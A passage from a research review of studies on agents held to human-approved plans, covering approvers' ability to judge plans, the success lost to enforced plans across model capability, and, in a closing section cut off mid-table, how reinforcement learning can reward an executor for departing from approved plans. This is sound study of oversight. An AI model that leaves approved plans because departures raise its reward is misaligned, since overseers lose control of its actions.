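| Source | Agents | Human-curated skills | Self-written skills |
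|---|---|---|---|
| *SoK* | average over all configurations | +16.2 | −1.3 |
| *SkillsBench*, current version | three configurations | +18.2 to +24.8 | −8.1 to −11.5 |
| *Skill∞* | agent in the main comparison | +10.9 | −2.6 |
| *OpenSkill* | GPT 5.2 | +19.8 | a gain |

The human-curated skills therefore improve performance by about 11 to 25 points. They probably help because they contain knowledge the model lacks, and a model adds nothing by writing down what it already knows. That would explain why self-written skills don't help, but not why they lower performance by 8 to 11 points. The loss may occur because a faulty skill folder misleads the new session, which has no record of how sure the writer was of each instruction.

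The rule has exceptions. GPT 5.2 did better with its own skills than with none, while Opus 4.6 did not. Automatically produced skills can also match or beat curated ones. In *Skill∞*, an automatic method that started from a generic skill reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for human-curated skills. But *OpenSkill* reports that two other automatic methods lowered GPT 5.2's success rate from 25.0% to 11.2% and 15.6%.

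### Instructions that the agent could do without

Many software projects now keep a file, often named AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how the project works. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) tested model-written files on SWE-bench tasks and developer-written files on a new set of issues from the projects that used them. The files did not generally raise success in either setting, and they increased the cost of running the agents by more than 20% on average. They failed to help even though the agents followed their instructions well.

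Project overviews did not help either, probably because an agent can get the same information by reading the code. Gloaguen still recommends the files for nonstandard coding practices, which an agent could not guess.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that an average near zero could mean the effect is small everywhere, gains on some tasks cancel losses on others, or the experiment was too small to detect the difference. It also notes that a single short project-specific command might save an agent from failed searches and so reduce the total cost.

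### Making the agent use what it reads

A supplied method may also fail to help because the agent reads it and carries on as before. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having coding agents choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that handles images and text. A fixed program trained the model and scored it on eight benchmarks, and the agent used the score to revise its choice, ten times per session. The model scored 28.8 without this training, 31.9 when trained on random examples and 37.1 when trained on the whole pool.

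The researchers then gave Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.7, increasingly strict instructions.

| Instructions | Average score | Range | Rounds that tried a new type of method | Rounds with only a weakly justified adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 33.7 | 32.5–34.0 | 27% | 47% |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 33.7–34.0 | 43% | 46% |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 33.4–33.7 | 38% | 37% |
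| Must cite evidence for every change | 32.9 | 32.5–33.3 | 34% | 9% |
| Must adapt a published method in every round | 34.0 | 32.6–34.9 | 67% | 0% |

The optional material hardly changed the scores. The agent mentioned more methods in its notes but mostly kept adjusting how many examples it took from each source. When it had to adapt a published method every time, it tried approaches it had otherwise avoided. In its best session, it picked the examples on which the model made large errors, then dropped the most extreme ones because they were probably faulty. That selection scored 34.9, more than an existing method achieved with 100,000 examples. The optional summaries had also offered published methods, so the requirement to use one made the difference.

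However, the average gain from that obligation is only 0.3 points, and individual sessions differed by much more. Kang and colleagues point out that both strict versions combine several requirements, so the experiment can't show which one mattered. Requiring the agent to cite evidence lowered the average score by 0.8 points, although the share of rounds with concrete evidence rose from 57% to 91%. An approver who read only the agent's reasons would probably have preferred those sessions to the more successful ones without guidance.

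An obedient agent also follows bad advice. Vaughan's blog post *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) summarises a study in which coding models attempted the same problems with a correct diagnosis in the prompt and with a deliberately wrong one. GPT-5-Codex solved 450 problems either way and another 68 only with the correct diagnosis, so with the wrong one it failed about 13% of the problems it could otherwise solve. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that the model could often succeed despite a wrong instruction. An enforced plan would leave it less room to do so. Omissions can also do harm. Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete version of the standard repair plan was worse than no plan.

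### Choosing between two plausible plans

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested whether people can tell which of two plans will help them. The researchers collected 150 school mathematics problems and 150 trivia questions that require several facts. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly without a plan, and corrected or rewrote faulty ones. For each question, one of four language models wrote two plans that differed in strategy, detail and number of steps. The researchers told the models not to reveal any answers and checked the plans by hand.

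The 126 participants worked through the questions on a website. Most of them first saw both plans and chose the one they expected to help them answer faster or more accurately. The website then gave them one of the two at random, whatever they had chosen, and showed it one step at a time. They had a calculator for the mathematics, a Wikipedia search for the trivia and 180 seconds per question. The study produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts at following a plan.

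A skilled participant may succeed with a poor plan, so the researchers couldn't simply compare success rates. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions together:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the participant's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. A related equation uses the time participants took to answer correctly. Both plans are for the same question, so the one with the lower β helped more. If γ is 1, for example, a participant with a skill of 0 succeeds 73% of the time when β is −1 and 27% when β is 1.

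The table shows how often different predictors picked the plan that helped people more. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Predictor | Mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| People's majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's preference | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
| Results of a GPT-4o agent that followed the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

With 150 questions of each kind, these rates have a margin of error of about 8 points, so the data don't show that people's preferences were better than guessing. The measure of helpfulness is also noisy because each plan had only about seven attempts. The analysis must sometimes have identified the wrong plan as the better one, which pulls every predictor's accuracy towards 50%.

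The random assignment avoids this problem. Participants who received the plan they had chosen were generally no faster or more accurate than those who received the other one. They were judging plans for their own use, so they knew the executor's abilities better than someone approving plans for an agent does.

Reward models, acting as automated approvers, picked the plan that helped the agent only 35% to 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The agent was a ReAct loop that had to submit an answer to each step before it saw the next. The reward models matched people's preferences more often, in 53% to 67% of cases. Balepur and colleagues suggest that such models learn what people like, including preferences unrelated to success.

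People tended to like short plans, and in trivia they also liked plans that repeated words from the question. These and other simple features of the text explained 12% to 14% of the variation in people's preferences, but at most about 5% of the variation in how much the plans helped.

Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 cases in which most participants preferred the less helpful plan. One case asks how many three-pointers a player averages per game if she scores 345 points over 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers per game. The popular plan uses season totals. The other, less familiar plan first divides 345 by 15 to get 23 points per game, which keeps the numbers small. Everyone who followed it got the answer right, compared with 30% of those who followed the popular plan.

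Other faults appeared only when someone carried out the plan. One task was to find which country invented the sport that the Auckland Aces play. The preferred plan used a single search, which led one participant to an irrelevant page. The less popular plan split the question into two searches, and everyone who used it succeeded.

The researchers then examined 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans. Most failed because the person or agent carried out a correct step badly, such as by counting six letters in "Jessica". An approver who checks only whether each step is correct would pass such a plan.

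The participants could apparently reject a clearly wrong plan but could not rank two that both looked reasonable. Some comparisons were attention checks that included such a plan, and only seven people failed the study's checks.

### Correcting a plan before it runs

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) let people change the plan. Their 248 participants worked on six simulated everyday tasks with an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an older model. The assistant wrote a plan, and a program turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer.

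One group of participants could only watch. A second could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A third could check each action as it came up and approve it, comment on it or replace it. The last group could do both. Nobody could change the plan once execution had started.

The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. Three of the assistant's original plans were flawed and three were good. The table shows plan quality before and after editing, with averages for the two groups that edited, and the percentage of tasks with a correct outcome in each group.

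| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | Only watched | Checked actions | Edited plan only | Edited and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
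| Plan a trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing clearly helped with one task. The currency plan put two transactions in one step, so the program carried out only one, and the task always failed unless someone split the step. Even then, at most 13% of the participants who could edit got a correct outcome, although the tutorial had explained how steps become actions. On the tasks with good plans, editing lowered the quality every time, and success on the alarm task fell from 95% to 75%. The damage may be slightly greater than reported, because He and colleagues excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans.

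None of the differences between the average success rates is statistically significant. Checking actions during execution had a steadier effect than editing, mainly because it let people stop the assistant from choosing an unsuitable trip. Taking part in either stage increased people's mental effort and made them less confident in that stage.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that received the plans unedited, an average of 87% trusted the plans the researchers rated as flawed and 87% trusted those rated as good, so their trust did not indicate plan quality. One participant "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

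Trusting a plan rated 3 was not always a mistake. The credit-card plan, for example, led to a correct outcome 78% of the time without any help. The trip plan had a perfect rating but succeeded only 6% of the time because the assistant picked the wrong itinerary. About a third of all tasks with top-rated plans failed, almost always because the model filled in an action's details wrongly or produced no valid action. The risky tasks were also the ones with flawed plans, so the study can't separate the effects of risk and plan quality.

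### What the approver's mistakes cost

If an approver chooses among several plans, the adherence cost has two parts:

adherence cost = [S(free) − S(best plan)] + [S(best plan) − S(approved plan)]

The *approver's error* is the difference between the best plan on offer and the approved plan. It is zero if the approver picks the best plan and positive otherwise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that free execution succeeds 70% of the time and the planner offers two plans, one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 50%. An approver who always picks the better plan gets an adherence cost of −10 points. An approver who picks it 52% of the time, like the participants who judged mathematics plans, gets a success rate of 65.6% and an adherence cost of +4.4 points. The approver's error is the 14.4-point difference between the two success rates, which turns a gain into a loss with the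 same executor and plans.

When approvers accept or refuse a single plan, the benefit depends on how much more often they accept sound plans than broken ones. Suppose 70% of a planner's plans are sound and succeed 80% of the time, and the rest are broken and succeed 10% of the time. Without an approver, the success rate is 59%. If the planner writes a new plan after each refusal, an approver who accepts 87% of both kinds leaves the rate at 59% and only adds delay. If the approver still accepts 87% of the sound plans but only 10% of the broken ones, success rises to about 77%. A high approval rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the approver can tell sound plans from broken ones.

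Approvers can also make a good plan worse by editing it. On the alarm task, the groups with automatic execution differed only in whether people could edit the plan, so the 20-point drop directly measures the approvers' error. On the currency task, the same comparison shows a 10-point gain from allowing edits.

Both experiments used people with no special knowledge of the tasks. Specialists, such as a developer reviewing a repair plan for code they maintain, may be much better judges, given how much human-curated procedures helped on *SkillsBench*. Both experiments also scored plans on how well they got the task done. Balepur and colleagues measured accuracy and speed, while He and colleagues measured how fully the plan covered the task and whether the outcome was correct. An approver who refuses a plan because it would send a customer's bank details to an outside service gets no credit on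 these measures.

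## Does the cost grow as models become more capable?

A plan that helps a weak agent complete a task may only hinder a stronger one. Developers who hold agents to approved plans therefore need to know whether doing so will reduce performance more when they switch to better models.

Suppose an executor solves a share p of the tasks under free execution. A plan *rescues* a share r of the tasks that the executor would otherwise fail, and *ruins* a share c of the tasks that it would otherwise solve. Then:

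adherence cost = pc − (1 − p)r

In an invented example, a plan lets an executor solve 30% of the tasks it would fail alone (r = 0.3) but makes it fail 10% of the tasks it would solve alone (c = 0.1). An executor that solves 20% of the tasks alone gains 22 percentage points from the plan, and one that solves 90% loses 6. The plan has no net effect on an executor whose success rate alone is r/(r + c), which is 75% here.

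If r and c stay the same as models improve, the cost grows, because a stronger model has more successes to lose and fewer failures to rescue. But a better model may also handle surprises within a step or write better plans, as in the earlier four-step example. Either would lower c.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves a similar result for groups of agents that revise their answers after reading one another's. If r is the chance that a round of discussion corrects a wrong answer and c is the chance that it spoils a right one, a round lowers accuracy only if accuracy already exceeds r/(r + c). This threshold is 45% if discussion is about 1.2 times as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one, and 75% if it is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. A threshold measured on one system therefore may not hold for another. The proof assumes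 that r and c stay constant regardless of how many of the other agents are right.

### Imposed teamwork and the 45% threshold

The best-known threshold comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of multi-agent system, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. This gave 260 combinations, because one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. Every system had the same maximum number of steps in total. The four arrangements were:

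- *independent*: several agents work separately and an aggregator joins their results;
- *centralised*: an orchestrator divides the task among the other agents, follows their progress and combines their work;
- *decentralised*: the agents discuss the task with one another;
- *hybrid*: an orchestrator directs agents that can also talk among themselves.

The centralised arrangement is the closest to an approved plan, because an orchestrator imposes a task breakdown on the agents that do the work. But nobody approves the breakdown, and the orchestrator directs the work over several rounds instead of setting it all out at the start. The table gives average success rates, ordered by how well the single agent did.

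| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralised | Best of the four arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |
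| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |

Kim and colleagues report these effects as relative changes. Their largest gain, +80.8% on Finance Agent, is an increase of 28.2 percentage points. Their largest loss, −70.0% with the independent arrangement on PlanCraft, is a drop of 39.8 points, to a success rate of 17.0%.

The type of task explains these two extremes better than model strength does. On a financial question, one agent can study regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the effect on its operations, without waiting for each other. The steps of a PlanCraft task have to happen in sequence. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the diorite and crafts the wall. The centralised system gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the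 inventory.

To find the threshold, Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts success from properties of the model, the task and the arrangement. Two of its terms determine what extra agents add. In standardised units, more agents contribute +0.040, and the product of single-agent success and the number of agents contributes −0.236. With P as the single-agent success rate, the benefit of more agents disappears when

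0.040 − 0.236P = 0

which gives P = 0.17, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average. Converted back, this is a success rate of about 45%.

This figure is very uncertain because the 0.040 is not distinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.074 to 0.155). Even if the −0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The equation explains about 37% of the variation in combinations that Kim and colleagues held back from the fitting. It was more useful for choosing an arrangement, correctly predicting the best one for 87% of those combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice.

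The threshold also concerns success on a task, which depends on the task's difficulty as well as the model's strength. Kim and colleagues label single-agent success a proxy for task difficulty. Success rose with their separate measure of model capability under all the arrangements, with no sign of flattening. They left the product of capability and coordination overhead out of the equation to avoid fitting noise, although that term would have tested most directly whether overhead hurts stronger models more. Their results are better evidence that imposed structure hurts on tasks the agent already does well than that it hurts stronger models.

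### A test with simulated customers

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, applied the 45% rule to customer service. They used τ²-bench, in which an agent talks with a simulated airline, retail or telecoms customer. The score depends mainly on the final state of the database or, in the telecoms tasks, of the customer's device.

The single agent handled everything. In the multi-agent version, an orchestrator planned the work and talked to the customer, a database agent carried out its instructions, and a third agent advised on company policy. This is close to a split between planner and executor, except that the orchestrator decides what to do next after every message. Yang and Shi ran six models in the three settings, and 13 pairings of model and setting passed their basic checks. Each pairing had 50 tasks, which every system attempted three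 times.

The single agent did better in 12 of the 13 pairings, and the average loss from using a team was 28 points. In the other pairing, GPT-5-nano on airline tasks, the single agent scored 42.7% and the team 45.3%, a difference within the margin of error. The rule predicted that teams would help in the two pairings clearly below 45%, but they scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent.

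The largest losses came where the single agent was strongest. On telecoms tasks, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 91.3% to 10.7%. Yang and Shi could not confirm that losses grow with capability, although this pattern suggests it. They measured each model's capability by its success in the other two settings and estimated how the team's gain changed with it. The estimated change was −0.41 points of gain for every point of capability (95% interval −1.51 to +0.68), so the data fit a steep decline, no change or an increase.

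The six models can't be ranked by capability in one order that holds across the three settings, because differences between particular pairings of model and setting were larger than any general trend. Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model running in compressed form on a laptop, solved 94.7% of the telecoms tasks, more than any of the OpenAI or Google models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 78.7% of the airline tasks but 34.0% of the telecoms tasks.

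The agent team also had a design fault. Its orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, so it sometimes ordered steps that did not exist or filled in the wrong fields. The database agent followed only 25% of the orders to change data exactly as written. Yang and Shi had promised to fix any such failure and rerun the experiment, but they reported results from the unrepaired system. In a small later test of 18 orders, a repair raised the share to 72%.

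Limits on text generation also hurt the team. In the Gemini 3 Flash telecoms pairing, 68% of the team's conversations hit the limit, and none of those succeeded. Removing the limit in the three pairings at or below 45% brought the team level with the single agent at best, while using 5.5 times as much text. Using a different model to play the customer turned the tie with GPT-5-nano into a 10-point gain for the team. The experiment is strong evidence against this particular team but weak evidence about how capability changes the performance cost.

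### Scaffolds that help weaker models most

Other studies vary the whole scaffold, which many researchers now call a *harness*. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a strong model build a scaffold for a weaker one. The tasks were questions about what characters in a story believe, want or know about each other. The builder saw the answers to 5% of the questions, improved its scaffold over several rounds and then submitted it for the full test.

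With the best scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 0.49 to 0.91. The stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained less. Qian and colleagues attribute most of the gains to moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, sending each type of question to a suitable procedure and enforcing the answer format. On one of the four benchmarks, the builders found rules that fully determined the answers.

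These scaffolds resemble an enforced plan from a better-informed planner, so it makes sense that the weaker target gained more. But a stronger target also starts nearer the maximum score, so it has less room to improve. The study tested only two targets, and the same scaffold never lowered the stronger model's score, so the results show a shrinking benefit but not a growing cost.

In software repair, *Beyond the Model* (2026) compares elaborate scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent, a very simple one, by matching entries for the same models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The elaborate scaffolds added 9.6 and 13.6 points at the weaker end and less with stronger models, though the gains did not fall smoothly in every series of models. The suggested explanation is that very weak models can't use a complicated scaffold reliably, while strong ones solve most issues without it. In the formula,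 r would first rise with capability as models learn to use the help, and the gain would then shrink because few failures are left to rescue.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) describes mini-SWE-agent as roughly 100 lines of code. Its reported results on SWE-bench Verified are similar to those of systems about a thousand times larger. The developers reported these scores themselves, for different models at different times, so they show only that a simple scaffold can be enough. Models that remember answers from training will also solve those issues under any scaffold, which narrows the gap between scaffolds among the top scores.

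### Stronger models that gained as much or more

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting data that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He used its two easier levels, with 53 and 86 questions, and gave each model three attempts per question under each of three scaffolds:

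- a ReAct loop;
- a planner that divides up the task, an actor that does the parts and a rater that reviews progress;
- a planner that writes a plan without using any tools, followed by an executor that receives the plan in a fresh prompt.

The third scaffold is an advisory plan.

Starace's main measure is the difference between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. At Level 1, this gap was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest Anthropic model, and 13 for Opus 4.7, the strongest. It was 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 for GPT-5.5. These figures match the prediction. At Level 2, the gaps were 20 points for Haiku, 17 for Gemini, 14 for Opus, 10 for Sonnet 4.6 and 6 for GPT-5.5, with no clear order by capability.

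These Level 2 figures count as failures the many Anthropic runs that a software fault stopped. When Starace excluded the affected runs, the Opus gap doubled to 28 points and the Sonnet gap rose from 10 to 22. Both models did clearly worse with the ReAct loop than with either structured scaffold. On this reading, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structure on the harder questions, which is the opposite of the prediction.

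This evidence against a growing cost has several weaknesses:

- **Tools.** The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a web-search tool and a text editor. The loop was the worst scaffold for Opus, so the 28 points mix the effect of structure with the effect of different tools.
- **Reasoning.** Starace had planned to let the models reason at length before answering but switched this off to control costs. A separate planning step may have replaced some of the missing reasoning, and might help less when models can reason as usual.
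- **Missing runs.** He completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs, but the gaps were uneven. Opus finished only 82% and 79% of its Level 2 runs under the structured scaffolds. Whether its gap was 14 or 28 points depends on what the lost runs would have done.
- **No direction.** The gap between the best and worst scaffold is never negative, and chance variation among three scores widens it. It measures how much the scaffold matters, not whether a plan helps.

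Counting lost runs as failures could also have led to the false conclusion that structure substantially reduced the performance of Opus, the strongest Anthropic model. At Level 1, ReAct was the best scaffold for Opus, beating the worst by 13 points when lost runs counted as failures but by only 3 points when they were excluded.

*Harness-Zero* (2026) provides clearer evidence that some kinds of control need a capable model. One copy of a model proposes each step, and another copy reviews it and can replace it before it runs. Across four models tested on the USPTO benchmark, the reviewer's advantage over a scaffold written as fixed code grew with the strength of the model. With the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B, the reviewer replaced 66.0% of the steps and did more harm than good. When the same model does the work and approves it, a stronger model can reduce the success lost to approval, although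 a run took 237 seconds on average, compared with 100 seconds with mini-SWE-agent.

Other comparisons of scaffolds show no consistent trend as models become more capable. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five scaffolds on small models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, and the choice of scaffold mattered at every size. With the largest model, the other four scaffolds scored 0.075 to 0.819 below the best. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), the scaffold OpenCode had a solve rate 8 to 9 points lower than two rivals with the model Qwen3.8-27B, but did better than both with another model. Some of these differences have simple causes. For example, mini-SWE-agent never shortens its record of past steps, so long runs can exceed the amount of text the model can read, which ended 11 of 45 runs with the Qwen model on a set of hard tasks.

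### Twelve comparisons with an enforced plan

None of these studies uses software to hold models of different strength to a plan. Oota and colleagues did this with three models, so their results allow a rough calculation. Each cell in the table gives the model, its free success rate and its adherence cost in points under their strictest executor, which carries out the model's own plan without replanning.

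| Benchmark | Best free score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen, 53.5%: −1.5 | DeepSeek, 44.0%: −11.6 | Gemma, 11.2%: −40.3 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek, 5.8%: +1.0 | Gemma, 5.1%: −9.6 | Qwen, 4.2%: +0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek, 38.4%: +1.2 | Qwen, 17.9%: −12.4 | Gemma, 12.7%: −12.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek, 45.5%: +8.3 | Qwen, 33.2%: −3.2 | Gemma, 31.8%: +2.8 |

On every benchmark, the model with the best free score gained the least from the plan or lost the most. Among the other models, the plan's effect followed the order of their free scores only on ALFWorld. On WebArena, for example, the plan helped the model with the second-best free score and hurt the one with the third-best.

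The pattern among the top models is partly arithmetic, because the models are ranked by free score and the cost is the free score minus the score under the plan. If chance raises a model's free score, its apparent cost rises by the same amount. Even if free and planned scores were unrelated and varied equally, the one of two models with the better free score would have the higher cost three times in four, instead of half the time.

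Yang and Shi work out how large this effect can be. Let β be the true change in the gain from structure for each point of capability, and let λ be the share of the variation in measured baselines that reflects real differences between models. An analyst who compares the gain with its own baseline will then find, on average, a slope of

λβ − (1 − λ)

which is negative even if β is zero. Suppose true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. If researchers measure each from 20 tasks at around 50% success, λ is about 0.44 and the false slope is −0.56. Every extra point of baseline would seem to remove more than half a point of gain. With 500 tasks, λ is about 0.95 and the false slope shrinks to −0.05. Kim and colleagues used 20 tasks for each combination on two of their six benchmarks.

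Yang and Shi propose measuring capability on other tasks instead. In their simulations of studies with no real trend, the usual comparison showed a decline about 20% of the time, compared with 7% when capability was measured on other tasks.

The same remedy can be applied to Oota and colleagues' models by ranking them on each benchmark using their average free score on the other three. The order from strongest to weakest is then always DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemma, and the strongest model has the highest cost on three benchmarks instead of four. Averaged over all four, the adherence cost is −0.3 points for DeepSeek, −4.1 for Qwen and −14.8 for Gemma. The plan still seems to help weaker models more, with a benefit close to zero for the strongest.

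Two facts weaken this result. With only three models, a trait unrelated to capability would match the ranking one time in six. The trend also depends on the kind of enforced plan. The hierarchical executor, which works through subgoals, showed no regular trend across the models, raising success by an average of 13.1 points for DeepSeek, 9.5 for Qwen and 18.6 for Gemma.

Gemma solved 11.2% of the household tasks under free execution, more than 30 points below the other two models, but was within 2 points of Qwen on WebArena. It may handle the ReAct loop badly in the household simulation, a possibility that repeating the experiment would not rule out. If it does, almost any other control program would have helped, and the 40-point gain is weak evidence about plans or capability in general.

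### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

Measuring the performance loss in percentage points can also mislead, because a model cannot lose more successes than it has. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests of plans fixed before the agent reads any data, the strict plan lowered the AgentDojo success rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.5 by the same 20.6 points, but Flash-Lite lost about three-quarters of the tasks it had solved and GPT-5.5 lost about one-quarter.

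In those tests, the newer models lost a smaller share of their successes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each lost about a quarter, while GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash-Lite lost between 65% and 74%. On the industrial maintenance tasks, the newer two lost 23% and 9%, and the older three between 33% and 58%. These results suggest that the loss does not grow as models become more capable, probably because each model wrote its own plans and the newer ones planned for more possibilities. Foerster and colleagues likewise expected better planners to narrow the gap in computer use. But the five models come from several generations and differ in more than capability, and Fable 5's refusals lowered both of its AgentDojo scores.

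Whether the cost appears to grow with capability can therefore depend on how it is measured. In percentage points, a model that starts at 28% cannot lose as much as the 53.7 points that GPT-4.1 lost. As a share of the starting score, a weak model's loss is unstable because it is divided by a small number. A model that starts near 100% has almost no room to benefit from a plan, however good.

The amount of computation matters too. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems, which often compare a group of agents with one attempt by a single agent. Of 123 comparisons in which the group won, 53 became ties or losses when the single agent also got several attempts. In one of the studies, a single attempt averaged 67.0%, a debate among agents 71.5% and a majority vote over five independent answers 74.7%. Debate beat the single attempt by 4.5 points but lost by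 about 3 points to the vote, which used less computation. If repeated attempts help stronger models more or less than weaker ones, a study that ignores this may attribute the difference to structure. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also calls his tests of capability thresholds exploratory.

### Which studies vary a plan?

Most of the evidence is about how agents or tools are arranged, with little about plans. The table shows what each study changed and what happened as models got stronger.

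| Study | What changed between conditions | Did software enforce a plan? | Pattern with stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Number of agents and how they communicate | No | Gains faded above about 45% single-agent success |
| Yang and Shi | One agent or a team of three | No | Team lost in most pairings; trend unclear |
| Qian and colleagues | Scaffold that a stronger model built | Partly, through fixed code | Smaller gain for the stronger of two targets |
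| *Beyond the Model* | Scaffold | No | Gains shrank, but not smoothly |
| Starace | Scaffold, including one with an advisory plan | No | No consistent order |
| *Harness-Zero* | Review of each step before it runs | No | Gains from review grew |
| Oota and colleagues | Enforcement of the model's own plan | Yes | Gains shrank with a fixed plan; no order with a hierarchical one |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Plan fixed before the agent reads any data | Yes | Newer models lost a smaller share of their successes |

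In the last two studies, each model wrote its own plans, so the planner improved together with the executor. An organisation might instead keep a procedure that a person approved years ago and give it to ever better models. The four-step example suggests that the performance cost would grow fastest in this case, where the executor improves but the plan does not, though none of these studies tests it. Aghion and Tirole's account of delegation points in the same direction, because an approver loses more by overriding a better-informed executor.

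### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would give the same plans to models of very different capability and change only how strictly a program enforces the plans. It would need perhaps ten models from several developers and generations. The researchers would rank the models' capability on separate tasks, so that each model's score without enforcement is used only to calculate the cost.

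Before any model attempted a task, specialists would write two plans for it, one sound and one with a known flaw. Each model would also write its own plan. The program would run each model without a plan, with a plan as advice, with a plan enforced, and with a plan enforced but open to changes that an approver accepts. The tools, reasoning settings and computation limit would be the same in every run, and the researchers would repeat runs that crashed instead of counting them as failures.

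Unpublished tasks would prevent models from relying on remembered answers. Some should give the planner everything it needs at the start, while others should reveal important facts only along the way, because the two kinds could show different trends. The tasks should be hard enough that the strongest model fails some and easy enough that the weakest solves a reasonable number.

Each model would have to attempt every task several times under each condition. If an executor had an even chance of solving every task, then in a second round of free execution it would fail about half of the tasks it had solved in the first and solve about half of those it had failed, although nothing had changed. Repeated attempts let researchers estimate the chance of success on each task with and without the plan, and so separate the real r and c from luck.

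The experiment would be expensive. If success rates are near 50% and the runs are independent, measuring one adherence cost with a margin of error of 3 points takes about 2,100 runs per condition. Testing ten models under four conditions with a single type of plan would take about 84,000 runs, whereas Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations. Their experience also suggests adding models and kinds of task before adding repetitions. Their simulation had estimated a 94% chance of detecting a decline of 0.3 points of gain per point of capability, but it left out the large differences between particular pairings that later hid any trend.

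If the performance loss grew under the specialists' plans but not under the models' own, the specialists' plans would not be good enough for the more capable models, and organisations could respond by letting better models propose new plans for approval. If it grew under both, enforcement itself would be limiting the models. The flawed plans would test whether stronger models lose more when an approver makes a mistake. Strict enforcement does more harm to an executor that could have noticed the flaw and worked around it than to one that would have failed anyway.

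## How does a performance cost turn into pressure to drop the plan?

A plan that lowers success can fall out of use even if nobody intends to abandon approval. An executor in training can learn to depart from the plan because departures earn more reward. Engineers and users can also compare results and remove whatever slows the agent down. Both are examples of *outcome pressure*, any force that rewards end results regardless of the steps that produced them.

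### When an executor gains by leaving the plan

Suppose developers train an executor by reinforcement learning. They want it to succeed and also to keep to approved plans, so they set

reward = success + λ × adherence

Success is 1 or 0, adherence runs from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight the developers give to adherence. If leaving the plan raises the chance of success by ΔS and lowers adherence by ΔA, the executor gains by leaving when

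ΔS > λ × ΔA

In the four-step example with invented numbers, ΔS is 0.22 for the strong executor and about −0.30 for the weak one. If leaving the plan means ignoring it altogether, adherence falls from 1 to 0. The table shows the average reward for each choice.

| Executor | Leaves the plan | Keeps the plan, λ = 0 | Keeps the plan, λ = 0.1 | Keeps the plan, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.876 | 0.656 | 0.756 | 0.956 |
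| Weak | 0.358 | 0.656 | 0.756 | 0.956 |

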